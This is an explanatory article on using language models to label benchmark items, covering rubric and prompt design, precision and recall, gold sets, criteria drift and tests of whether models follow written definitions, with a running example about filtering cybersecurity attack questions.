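# Labelling AI benchmark items with language models

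## What does it mean to label benchmark items with a language model?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each question or task, together with its answer key or the tests that check a solution, is an *item*. Most benchmarks report one score, usually the share of items a system gets right. That score depends on which items are in the collection, so people who build or study benchmarks often need to know more about each item, such as its subject, how hard it is, and whether its answer key is correct.

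Public benchmarks together hold hundreds of thousands of items, and reading them all by hand is slow, so many researchers use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sort them into categories. The researchers write a *rubric*, which lists the categories and the rules for telling them apart. They put the rubric and one item into a prompt, and the model returns a category, which is the item's *label*. The model, its prompt and the rule that turns its output into a decision are together called a *filter*, because the usual aim is to keep some items and drop others.

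Suppose a researcher has pooled 10,000 questions from public benchmarks and wants only those that test knowledge of attacking computer systems. There are 100 of them, though the researcher does not know that. One question asks which input would make a badly written login form reveal its database, and it clearly belongs. Another asks which firewall rule blocks a certain kind of traffic, but this is about defence rather than attack. A third asks in what year a famous computer worm spread, which is history. A keyword search for "attack" would miss the first question if it did not contain that word, and would include questions about heart attacks and chess.

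### Why sort items at all

The invented task resembles real ones. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a risk assessment of one of Amazon's models, judged whether the model could help attackers partly by testing it on a pool of public cybersecurity questions. The pool covered classes of vulnerability, but also secure coding and network forensics, which are mostly defenders' subjects. Nova Premier did clearly better on it than the earlier Nova Pro. Nobody can tell from that result alone whether the model improved at attack or defence, but labels on the items would settle the question.

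Benchmark names are poor guides to contents, which is a problem for the alternative of picking whole benchmarks by name. *CyberCertBench* (2026) lists several multiple-choice security sets that one could pick this way, including OCCULT, which concentrates on offensive tactics. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages, built to map what existing benchmarks cover. A small language model labelled each item by subject, by the skill it requires and by whether it depends on a particular culture. Of the English items, 65.1% fell outside the advertised subjects of their benchmarks. For instance, a benchmark for the use of software tools contained questions about old basketball rosters. The labelling model got the subject wrong for about 13% of items in validation, so the 65.1% figure is approximate, but errors at that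 rate could not produce so large a mismatch. The mix of subjects also affects rankings. Among 15 models, 29.5% of pairs swapped places between the science items and those on art and sports. Other researchers have mapped benchmarks in a similar way to see how much of the EU AI Act they address.

Some people sort items to remove the bad ones. Benchmark answer keys are rarely rechecked after release, and Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that later benchmarks copy them from earlier ones, including the errors. Land used the answers of 114 AI models and a statistical model of which test-takers get which questions right to flag suspect items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the rest. This method needs answers from many models but doesn't require reading the question, whereas a language-model filter works from the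 item's text.

A label can also be a number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics, each for one demand an item may make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each rubric has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved without her knowing may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and at 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied all 18 rubrics to 16,108 items. Researchers can use these ratings to find the level at which a given model starts to fail and to predict how it will do on new items. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, those predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o.

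### Labelling an item and grading an answer

Labelling benchmark items is easy to confuse with grading answers, which language models also do in AI evaluation. Many benchmarks contain open questions, and a language model marks the answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge or autograding. A grader takes an item and one system's answer to it, and returns a mark for that answer. A filter takes only the item and returns a label for it, so it can run before any system has taken the test. For the question about the login form, the filter determines whether the question tests attack knowledge, while the grader determines whether the input a model proposed would work.

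Grading and labelling both use "rubrics", which can be confusing because the word means something different in each. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric as a grading framework whose levels state what a response must contain. Zhou and colleagues' rubrics also have levels, but these levels describe the item. For labelling, a rubric is the text that defines the categories or levels and explains how to choose between them.

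Good results in grading are weak evidence about labelling. RAND found that grading against a single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, and in several cases matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. But a grader usually works with criteria meant for the question in front of it, whereas a filter has to apply one general definition to thousands of unrelated questions. A wrong label also changes the set of items on which every system is scored, while a wrong grade affects only one system's score on one item.

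### One pipeline from start to finish

Projects differ in detail, but they follow a fairly stable order of work. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) publicly documented most of the steps in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. They wanted to find out which benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) suit government work, so they labelled whole benchmark papers, but the same steps apply to labelling single items.

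They first collected papers with a keyword search, which left 1,312 after they removed 29 duplicates. For the 10,000 questions, the same step means putting every item into one format, with its answer options, answer key and source benchmark, and removing duplicates.

The researcher then has to write the rubric. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024), which tested language models as coders of political texts, argues that researchers can neither skip nor automate this step, because the same word covers different concepts in different projects. For example, one project on protests counts rallies in support of a person, while another coding scheme explicitly excludes them. "Cyber" is just as unclear, so the researcher has to decide, and write down, whether a question about recognising a fraudulent email tests knowledge of attack.

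People now use that rubric to label a modest number of items carefully, preferably twice each. The researcher will check the filter against these labelled items, called the *gold set*. Rystrøm and colleagues chose 54 papers, had two of the team label each one, and went through three rounds of examining disagreements and refining definitions. Much of the value comes from the disagreements, because if two experts label the fraudulent email differently, the rubric has a gap. The team chose the 54 papers using labels from a rough first version of the filter, rather than at random, to make sure that each category had at least two. In the invented task, a random sample could leave too few examples of a rare category, since 200 of the 10,000 questions would include about two that test attack knowledge.

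The researcher runs the filter on the gold set, studies the errors and revises the prompt. Rystrøm and colleagues started with the human labellers' instructions, then added and changed criteria until the filter agreed well enough with the experts and selected similar shares of papers. A prompt tuned on 54 cases may not work well on others, so the researcher should hold back part of the gold set until the tuning is finished.

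Labelling the whole collection should be routine. The researcher gives the model each item in a separate session, so that earlier items cannot affect later ones, and records the exact model, prompt and settings. Rystrøm and colleagues also had the model write a short analysis before each label and let it answer "Unknown".

After the run, people check a sample of the labels, because the gold set is small and was made before the run, and the remaining questions may include kinds of item that nobody thought of. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which labelled messages in chatbot conversations, had people audit 450, 600 and 180 messages for three groups of labels. The researchers then reviewed 200 more from one collection after the full pass. For the 10,000 questions, the sample has to include dropped items as well as kept ones so that people can see what the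 filter missed.

The check matters because careful labelling still leaves errors. The filter used by Rystrøm and colleagues labelled 27.3% of papers as built around linked steps of a real work process, while people labelled only 8.8% that way. Their main conclusion is that no benchmark meets all their criteria, and they argue that this conclusion is safer if the filter accepts more papers than people do. That is right for the work-process criterion. But the filter was stricter than people about relevance to the public sector (15.2% against 23.5%), so it could have dropped a benchmark that people would have kept.

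The last step is to publish the labels, ideally with the rubric, the prompt and the name of the model. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* presents its 16,108 rated items, drawn from 20 benchmarks, as a resource for others to use. Reuse makes published labels valuable, but it can also carry wrong labels into later work, just as it does with wrong answer keys.

### Four numbers from one small table

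Suppose the filter labels 200 of the 10,000 questions "cyber", and careful people then read all 10,000, which nobody would do in practice, and get the following counts.

| | Tests attack knowledge | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Filter gave the label "cyber" | 80 | 120 |
| Filter withheld it | 20 | 9,780 |

*Precision* is the share of labelled items that truly belong to the category. From the top row, it is 80 / (80 + 120) = 40%. *Recall* is the share of items in the category that the filter labelled. From the left column, it is 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. *Specificity* is the share of items outside the category that the filter left unlabelled. From the right column, it is 9,780 / (120 + 9,780) = 98.8%. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that truly belong to the category, which is 100 / 10,000 = 1% and does not depend on the filter.

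So the same filter can look excellent or poor, depending on the number its builder reports. It put 98.6% of the questions on the correct side. Yet anyone who took its 200 questions as a test of attack knowledge would have a test in which 120 questions measure something else. (Many papers report kappa instead, which is agreement beyond what chance would produce.)

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how the labels will be used. The International Network gives the example of hiring, where one firm may want high recall, so as not to miss strong candidates, and another high precision, so as to screen out weak ones. A researcher who plans to read all 200 labelled questions by hand can accept 40% precision, since the reading will remove the 120 that were wrongly included, but should worry about the 20 that were missed. A researcher who uses the 200 unchecked to compute a published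 score should worry more about the 120. Precision is also much easier to measure, because it requires reading only the 200 labelled questions, whereas the 20 missed ones are scattered among the other 9,800.

### From codebooks and crowd workers to language models

Social scientists were sorting texts by written rules long before language models could do it. A political scientist who wanted to count protests wrote the rules in a *codebook*, trained students to apply them, and measured how often the students agreed. Trained coders do good work but are expensive. Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone can do small tasks for small payments, were cheaper, and in 2008 Snow and colleagues raised the obvious worry about such labels in the title of their paper, *Cheap and Fast—But Is It Good?* Many projects used both, with trained coders labelling a small gold set and crowd workers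 labelling the bulk of the data. Today's pipeline divides the work the same way, but with a language model in place of the crowd workers.

By the end of 2022, papers such as *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) had already tested language models as a substitute for human annotators. The following spring, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, with Mechanical Turk workers. Both received the same written instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles that trained students had already labelled. On average, the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers, and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the workers' price.

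"Accurate" here means in agreement with the students, and only on texts where two students had agreed with each other, which leaves out many of the hard cases. By this measure, the model was right only 59% of the time on one two-way choice, whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation. Gilardi and colleagues also found that two runs of the model agreed with each other more often (91% or 97%, depending on the settings) than two students did (79%). This consistency doesn't show that the labels were correct, because a model can make the same mistake in both runs.

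The result has held up fairly well. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4 later outperformed human annotators at labelling political tweets, and that freely available models also outperformed Mechanical Turk workers. Crowd workers also became a doubtful standard for comparison, since Veselovsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that they were themselves widely using language models for writing tasks.

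Later work asked whether the conclusions drawn from a model's labels are correct. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on language models as annotators in social science. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, and more than half of those 85 gave no attention to validating the model. Baumann and colleagues then redid 37 published labelling tasks with 18 models and tested hypotheses on the resulting labels. Even with the strongest models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. Those models are now more than a year old, but the study found that accurate labellers also led to wrong conclusions, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

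*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem. A filter may match the gold set because it applied the rubric, or because the model had already learned a meaning of "cyber" close to the rubric's during training. Comparing the filter's labels with people's does not distinguish these cases unless the researcher needs a definition that differs from the usual one.

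## How is a good rubric and prompt written?

A human labeller can ask a colleague what "attack" covers, but a language model has only the prompt. The model gets the same prompt 10,000 times, so if the wording leaves something out, the same error recurs across the whole collection.

### The parts of a prompt

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends putting the context, the task and the expected output in the system prompt (standing instructions that most models accept separately) and only the text to be labelled in the user prompt. The task statement should clearly state the decision the model has to make. For benchmark items, it should also tell the model not to answer the question, because models normally answer questions they are given.

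The definitions of the categories come next. Halterman and Keith propose a standard entry for each category, which both people and models can use:

- the label name, exactly as the model should return it
- a definition, usually one sentence long
- a clarification, which adds conditions for belonging
- a negative clarification, which lists what does not belong
- a positive and a negative example, each with a reason where one helps

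They rewrote three existing codebooks this way. The longest has 142 categories and is about 3,900 words long, but the text it applies to is typically 16 words long.

The entry for RIOT in a codebook on political violence in Pakistan shows why exclusions matter. The definition covers a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent, so students fighting the police would count as a riot. But the clarification excludes clashes in which one side is a state force, and the negative clarification puts students of the Lal Masjid, a mosque in Islamabad, fighting the police under VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION instead. As an exception, two or more clashes around one event do count as a riot even if the police were involved. A filter given only the name and definition would put many clashes with police in the wrong category.

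Examples need checking against the definition too. One negative example under RIOT is a mob that beat up police officers after a raid on a gambling den. The codebook puts this under violent political demonstrations, which it defines as crowds responding to a political event, but a gambling raid is hardly a political event. Another example counts an attack on two brothers over a land dispute as a riot, though the definition requires sizeable groups. When an example and a definition conflict, the model has to follow one of them, and the researcher won't know which.

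Some items will still be borderline, and a good rule settles them with a question that has a clear answer rather than by impression. For example, in their prompt for government-relevant benchmarks, Rystrøm and colleagues tell the model to judge whether a benchmark's tasks are realistic by asking whether they produce work that someone would pay for, not merely whether they belong to a professional field.

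Other items cannot be decided, for example because the question refers to a missing diagram. The prompt can let the model answer "unclear" for these, which is called abstention. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, added an "Ambiguous" class for a similar purpose. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, provides a "cannot assess" verdict and several rules for handling it, such as skipping the criterion or counting it as failed. A filter also needs such a rule. Either a person reads the unclear items or the researcher drops them, and dropping them changes the benchmark.

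Many prompts ask for reasoning before the label. A model writes its output in order, so an explanation that comes after the label cannot affect it. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the evidence that reasoning helps as mixed and treat reasoning as a setting to try out. Rystrøm and colleagues required a one-sentence analysis for most criteria but not for whether a benchmark reports cost, and on cost their filter agreed perfectly with the experts. Plain factual questions may not need the extra step, though this wasn't a controlled comparison. Written reasons help people find gaps in a rubric, but they may not reflect how the model reached its label.

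The last part of the prompt specifies the output format. Halterman and Keith end theirs with a reminder to write only the label. A small model, Mistral-7B, added an explanation anyway, so their program looks for the first valid label in the output. This could pick the wrong label if the model gives its reasoning first, since the reasoning may mention several labels. Zhou and colleagues, whose ADeLe project rates items on scales, instead require a fixed closing sentence that contains the score. They still discarded 0.9% of items because the model returned no rating or one their program could not read, in some cases because the provider's content filter intervened. If a researcher is looking for questions about attacking computers, the items lost to the filter could well be the ones they want.

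### Four borderline questions

Suppose the researcher's first definition of "cyber" is "The question is about attacking computer systems." Before running anything, the researcher tries it on four questions.

1. Which of these four emails is fraudulent?
2. Which change to this login page would stop an attacker from reading the database?
3. At ten guesses a second, how long does it take to try every four-digit PIN?
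4. Which command lists the services that a remote computer offers over the network?

The definition covers the first three items because they are all about attacks in some sense, but what they test is spotting an attack, repairing a weakness and doing arithmetic. It probably excludes the fourth, which doesn't mention attacks, even though listing a target's services is a common early step in a break-in.

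The word "about" is the problem, because the researcher wants to know what a question requires. The second attempt is therefore "Answering correctly requires knowing how to carry out a step of an attack on a computer system." This wording excludes the email and PIN questions. It's still unclear whether the login page and network command questions meet it, because people who know how to repair the login page usually understand the attack as well, and administrators use the same network command on their own machines.

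Borderline items could be decided by whether the correct answer would help someone carry out an attack. The command would help, but the repair would not. Much ordinary networking knowledge would also help an attacker a little, so the definition has to specify which steps count. The result might look like this.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | You will see one benchmark question with its answer. Do not solve it. Decide whether it belongs to the category below. |
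| Label name | cyber |
| Definition | Answering correctly requires knowing how to carry out a step of an attack on a computer system. |
| Include | Finding a target's weaknesses, getting in, gaining further access, avoiding detection. The question need not mention an attack. |
| Exclude | Recognising, preventing or repairing attacks; history and law; questions that need only arithmetic or general computing knowledge. |
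| Positive example | "Which command lists the services that a remote computer offers?" This is a way to look for weaknesses. |
| Negative example | "Which change to this login page would stop an attacker?" The answer is a repair. |
| Borderline rule | If the question could fit both lists, ask whether the correct answer alone would help someone carry out one of the included steps. |
| Unclear | Use only if information needed for the decision is missing. |
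| Output | One sentence of reasoning, then a last line with only "cyber", "not cyber" or "unclear". |

Another researcher could reasonably exclude the network command, but it matters more that the choice is now written down and that other people can apply it. The label name is still "cyber", which suggests defence as well as attack, so the rubric depends heavily on its exclusions to rule out defence. The model may not follow them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that reversing the meaning of a grading criterion reversed the verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model and 32.2% for another.

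### Rubrics with levels

A rubric has to define levels when a researcher wants to know how much of something an item requires. ADeLe, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, is the most developed example for benchmark items. Of its 18 scales, 11 cover general abilities such as attention or logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how much material an item contains and how unusual it is, features that make the item harder without requiring more ability.

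Each rubric starts with a description of the demand, including where it stops and a neighbouring scale begins. Six levels follow, each with a short description and three example tasks, called anchors. The best anchors differ in only one respect. On the attention scale, a question about who wrote the rules of boxing is at level 2 with four answer options, and at level 3 with eight options and an extra sentence. The pair shows the model what raises an item's level.

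These rubrics also have exclusions. Technical vocabulary alone doesn't raise an item's level for verbal comprehension, because the knowledge scales already cover it. A multiple-choice question is typically at level 1 for verbal expression, even if the options are elaborate, because the test-taker only has to pick one.

What should "level 3" mean, though, if it is to be comparable between, say, attention and chemistry? Zhou and colleagues tie levels to how few people would succeed. If a share *p* of people can solve an item, the chance that a random group of *n* people includes at least one who can is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An item's level is the lowest number *l* for which this chance is at least 95% in a group of 10^*l* people. (The paper has "highest", which must be a slip, since the condition also holds for every larger group.)

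If one person in 100 can solve an item, a group of 100 includes a solver only 63% of the time, while a group of 1,000 almost always does, so the item is at level 3. By the same rule, level 1 covers items that about 26% to 95% of people can solve, level 2 about 3% to 26%, and level 3 about 0.3% to 3%. Solvers are about ten times rarer at each level after that.

Zhou and colleagues started from the knowledge scales, whose levels correspond roughly to stages of education from elementary school to graduate study, and extended the pattern to the other scales as a rule of thumb. Nobody checked the rule with groups of 100,000 people. The prompt doesn't mention it, so the model works only from the descriptions and anchors. The levels are therefore comparable across scales only to the extent that the rubric writers judged difficulty well.

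Each prompt contains one rubric and one item, and asks the model to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 0 to 5. This makes 289,944 ratings for the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 5 because both people and models find it hard to make finer distinctions with one rubric. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) first asked models to split 11 points between two opposite learning styles, but the scores were unstable. Results were more consistent when it asked only which of the two applied. The invented task needs only a yes or no, so using levels would add work and more chances for error.

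### One prompt or several

A researcher with many categories can put them all in one prompt or ask a separate yes-no question about each. The choice depends largely on whether the categories are mutually exclusive. Halterman and Keith used mutually exclusive categories and found in preliminary tests that separate questions did not improve accuracy. They suggest that the model needs to see the alternatives. For example, a model given only the entry for assassinations may label a drone strike as one, because the prompt doesn't show that drone assassinations have their own category.

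When several labels can apply to one item, asking about each label separately works better. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) labelled Polish texts for 24 qualities, such as sad, ironic or political. They trained small models either to give all 24 answers at once or to answer one yes-no question at a time. Yes-no questions did better on 21 of the 24 qualities with one model but only 14 with another, and many of the differences were tiny. The advantage was clearer for a model without this training. The reference labels came from a larger language model rather than from people, so the scores measure how closely the small models matched its labels.

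Asking 24 questions about a text takes less computation than it seems, because software can process the shared beginning of the prompts once and reuse the result. The part that changes between prompts should therefore come last. In a filter with one category, only the item changes, so the rubric goes first.

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) takes the opposite view and, as its full title says, attributes the waste to classifying one text at a time. The study also tested prompts for labelling a text on several variables at once. These prompts take more preparation because every labelled example must have the correct label for every variable. The study's combined prompt had 28 examples, whereas its single-variable prompts had two per category.

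The search for attack questions has only one category, so one yes-no question is enough, with a list of exclusions in place of other categories. The model could also work in two steps, first picking out questions on computer security and then separating attack from defence. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* used a similar split, first identifying whether a sentence was evaluative and then which kind of evaluation it contained.

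When a category has several criteria, the model can judge them together, or it can judge each one separately and a program can combine the answers. Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each criterion because the model's judgement of one can otherwise influence its judgement of the others. Separate calls also show which criterion is causing the errors.

The best direct evidence on this choice comes from grading. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026), the RAND study mentioned earlier, compared five designs. The simplest gives the model one rubric in one call. The second splits the rubric into a checklist, with a separate call for each entry, and the third splits it into weighted criteria and sub-criteria. In the fourth, a language model rewrites the rubric in more detail. In the fifth, a program called DSPy automatically searches for a better prompt. The table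 shows results for GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models in the study, as the average distance from the experts' grades as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| What the model graded | One rubric | Split rubric | Rewritten by a model | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Answers on biology | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
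| Attempts to order DNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The split version uses weighted criteria in the top two rows and a checklist in the bottom two. The single rubric was best or nearly best throughout. The gain from a single rubric mentioned earlier was relative to weaker models that used the same rubric, so it is little guide to how to write one. Checklists did help the three smaller models on the biology answers, perhaps because small models struggle to keep track of many criteria at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 0.263 to 0.155. But on the DNA task, the checklist made the same three models worse.

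These results count against assuming that more structure or detail is better, but they aren't conclusive for labelling. The models are old, and Dev and colleagues fitted the weights of the split criteria to 85 artificial examples, which may be why that design did badly. A researcher can reasonably start with one rubric in one prompt, and split it only if the errors show that the model is mixing up particular conditions.

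### How many labelled examples

A few examples in the prompt usually help a little. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met 27 criteria. It was right in 78.0% of 819 decisions without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 wrong decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch balanced the examples between positive and negative verdicts to keep the model from guessing how common each verdict is.

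Researchers with hundreds or thousands of labelled items may do better to train a model on them. On the same chemistry data, an older and much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained for the task reached 86.8%. Halterman and Keith improved their models' performance by up to 55% by training them, with between 4,710 and 20,978 labelled texts per codebook. Few benchmark researchers have that many labels, and a category with only 100 members has too few positive examples. Researchers with fewer labels are better off choosing a handful of examples that show where the boundary lies, such as the login page, than adding ten more obvious attacks.

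### Criteria change as people label

The four borderline questions changed the definition, and real items will change it again. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, named this *criteria drift*. In their study, people grading the outputs of language models needed criteria in order to grade, but worked out those criteria by grading. They added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing ones. One participant gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

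*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern but questioned whether people were discovering what they had wanted all along or adapting their criteria to the outputs they happened to see. The second possibility is a danger for a rubric. If the first 50 questions all come from one benchmark, the researcher may write rules that suit only that benchmark, so early batches should come from many sources.

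Raters' standards can also shift after the rubric is finished. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves and included control ideas in both, so that a change in the controls' ratings would reveal a change in the raters' standards. A labelling project can check for this shift by including some old items in each new batch. Whenever the rubric changes, people have to relabel the earlier items, or the gold set will mix labels based on two definitions.

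Rystrøm and colleagues planned for such changes by refining their definitions in three rounds. Before those rounds, they tried out their survey questions to make sure the labellers roughly agreed on the concepts. They then tuned for agreement with the experts and a similar selection rate, the share of papers that receive a label.

Neither goal is enough alone. A filter that labels exactly 100 of the 10,000 questions "cyber" has a perfect selection rate even if half of those labels are wrong. Agreement can be high even when all the errors go in one direction, which distorts any count based on the labels. The table shows the results of the tuning, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

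| | Linked steps of a work process | Realistic | Public sector | Reports cost | Reports fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Agreement of filter with experts | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Share selected by experts | 8.8% | 46.9% | 23.5% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| Share selected by filter | 27.3% | 63.6% | 15.2% | 6.1% | 9.1% |

The filter agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other on three criteria. This is probably partly because Rystrøm and colleagues kept only labels on which both experts agreed, which removes many hard cases. The numbers of papers are also small. All five of the filter's rates correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 33, so the perfect score for cost is probably based on two or three papers that report it.

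The failure on the work-process criterion is more instructive, because the final prompt has long instructions for it, including warnings against both over-counting and under-counting. In the survey, experts judged whether a benchmark *reports* performance on sub-tasks and whether these depend on each other. With the prompt, the model judged whether the tasks would *naturally involve* separate phases of work with useful intermediate results. Many more benchmarks meet the second description, which may explain why the filter selected three times as many. The opposite may have happened with the public sector, where experts judged relevance but the prompt required tasks unique to government. After several rounds of edits to a prompt, it is worth comparing it with the experts' instructions to check that both still describe the same criterion.

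### Separate items for tuning and checking

Rystrøm and colleagues describe no separate test set, so the agreement figures appear to come from the same papers used for tuning. Such figures tend to be too high, even when researchers are careful.

If a researcher tests ten prompts that are all truly 80% accurate on 54 labelled items, chance alone moves each result by about 5 percentage points in either direction (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 54)). The best result would on average be about 88% if the prompts erred independently. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but a researcher who picked the best prompt and reported its result would still overstate its accuracy. Revising one prompt ten times has the same effect, and it also adds rules that fit those particular items, such as an exclusion written for one odd question.

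The RAND study probably contains an example of this. It used an automatic search to improve prompts on artificial examples. On the real responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was then almost five times as high with the resulting prompt as with the plain rubric. Dev and colleagues suspect that the search had fitted the prompt to peculiarities of the artificial data.

The remedy is to reserve part of the gold set as test items, as in the pipeline described earlier. The rest are tuning items, which people can read, argue about and use as examples in the prompt. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* excluded from its later analysis all the data used to try out prompts. Halterman and Keith set aside 15% of each collection as a test set and did not use it in their study, so that it would remain fresh for later work.

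A test set no longer gives a fair estimate of a prompt's accuracy once its results have been used to revise the prompt. If the researcher runs the finished "cyber" prompt on the test set, finds that it accepts questions about repairing software, and adds an exclusion, those items have been used for tuning, and the revised prompt needs to be tested on new items.

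## Does the model apply the written definition or its own idea of the category?

A filter can do well on fresh test items without relying much on the rubric's definition, because the meaning of "cyber" that the model learned in training usually gives the same label. A similar labelled example in the prompt would also lead to that label. We therefore can't tell from a correct label whether the model used the definition, the meaning it learned in training, or the example.

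Only items for which the category's name, definition and examples imply different labels can show which of these the model is applying, and a gold set may contain few such items. Suppose the definition of "cyber" covers only attack questions, and the gold set has 50 attack questions, 20 defence questions and 230 on other subjects. A filter that ignored the definition and labelled everything on computer security "cyber" would still be right on 280 of the 300, or 93%. If the full collection has 100 attack questions and 400 defence questions, the same filter would have a precision of 20%.

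Researchers can create the disagreement themselves, by changing one part of the prompt and checking whether the labels change with it.

### Seven tests of a codebook

Halterman and Keith propose seven such tests. The first four need no human labels, so a researcher can run them before building a gold set.

| Test | What the researcher does | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Runs the ordinary prompt | Return a label from the codebook |
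| Definition recovery | Submits a definition from the codebook as the text to label | Return that definition's label |
| Codebook examples | Submits the codebook's own examples | Return the labels that the codebook gives them |
| Order | Reverses or shuffles the categories | Return the same labels as before |
| Exclusion | Adds an arbitrary exclusion to the codebook, a trigger word to the text, or both | Reject the label only when both are present |
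| Generic names | Replaces the label names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Label by definition |
| Swapped names | Gives each definition another category's name | Label by definition |

They ran the tests on the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, using four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the four did well on the first three tests, which require only matching one part of the prompt with another. The order of the categories affected all four models.

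The exclusion test is the most informative for a rubric like the one for "cyber", which relies on its exclusions. Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the text. They tested all four combinations of with and without each addition, and the model should reject the usual label only when both are present. A model that ignored the note would still get three right, so a pass requires all four. No model could have learned the elephant rule in training, so a model has to get it from the prompt. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, the two models that went on to this stage, did poorly. This may be partly because a passing mention of elephants isn't clearly a discussion of them, but both models also did worse when the category names were generic or swapped.

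Ordinary errors show the same weakness. Mistral-7B labelled a sentence about education funding as welfare "or" education, although the welfare entry explicitly excludes education. It also labelled a news report as a rally, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the report fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

### A prompt that did better without its definitions

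Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook one after another, a procedure known as ablation, and measured how well Mistral-7B did without them. They used F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and averaged it across categories, weighted by size. The full prompt scored 0.53. The score fell to 0.20 with only names and definitions left, then rose to 0.29 when they removed the definitions too, leaving only names.

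They suggest that the model may not have been adhering to the definitions, but the odd gain probably has more to do with the output format. Both stripped prompts also lacked the closing reminder to write only a label, and removing that reminder alone had cut the full prompt's score from 0.53 to 0.42. Mishra and colleagues later gave the same model a bare list of names for the same data but kept a reminder, and it scored 0.44, compared with 0.55 with the full codebook.

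Written definitions usually help. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of similar size on reports of political events, where the written rules depart from everyday usage. For example, staging a hunger strike is labelled PROTEST, but announcing one is THREATEN and ending one is YIELD. The average F1, with each category weighted equally, was 0.457 with only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases.

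That gain still leaves open whether a definition can replace a meaning that the model already has, or only sharpen it.

### The audit of November 2026

Mishra and colleagues tested this on the three collections that Halterman and Keith had prepared: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. In each collection's codebook, they gave every definition the name of a different category. A model that applies the written definitions should then give a text that people had labelled RIOT whatever name now stands above the definition of a riot. They reassigned the names in ten different ways, with 1,000 texts per collection. These are the average results for Mistral-7B.

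| | US protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 8 | 12 | 49 |
| Followed the new definition | 10.75% | 12.87% | 3.24% |
| Kept the original label | 55.80% | 20.93% | 30.25% |
| Gave another valid label | 32.35% | 65.34% | 57.94% |
| Gave no valid label | 1.10% | 0.86% | 8.57% |

Picking a label at random would match the new definition 12.5% of the time with eight categories, 8.3% with 12 and 2.0% with 49. Mistral-7B's labels therefore matched the definitions about as often as random labels would.

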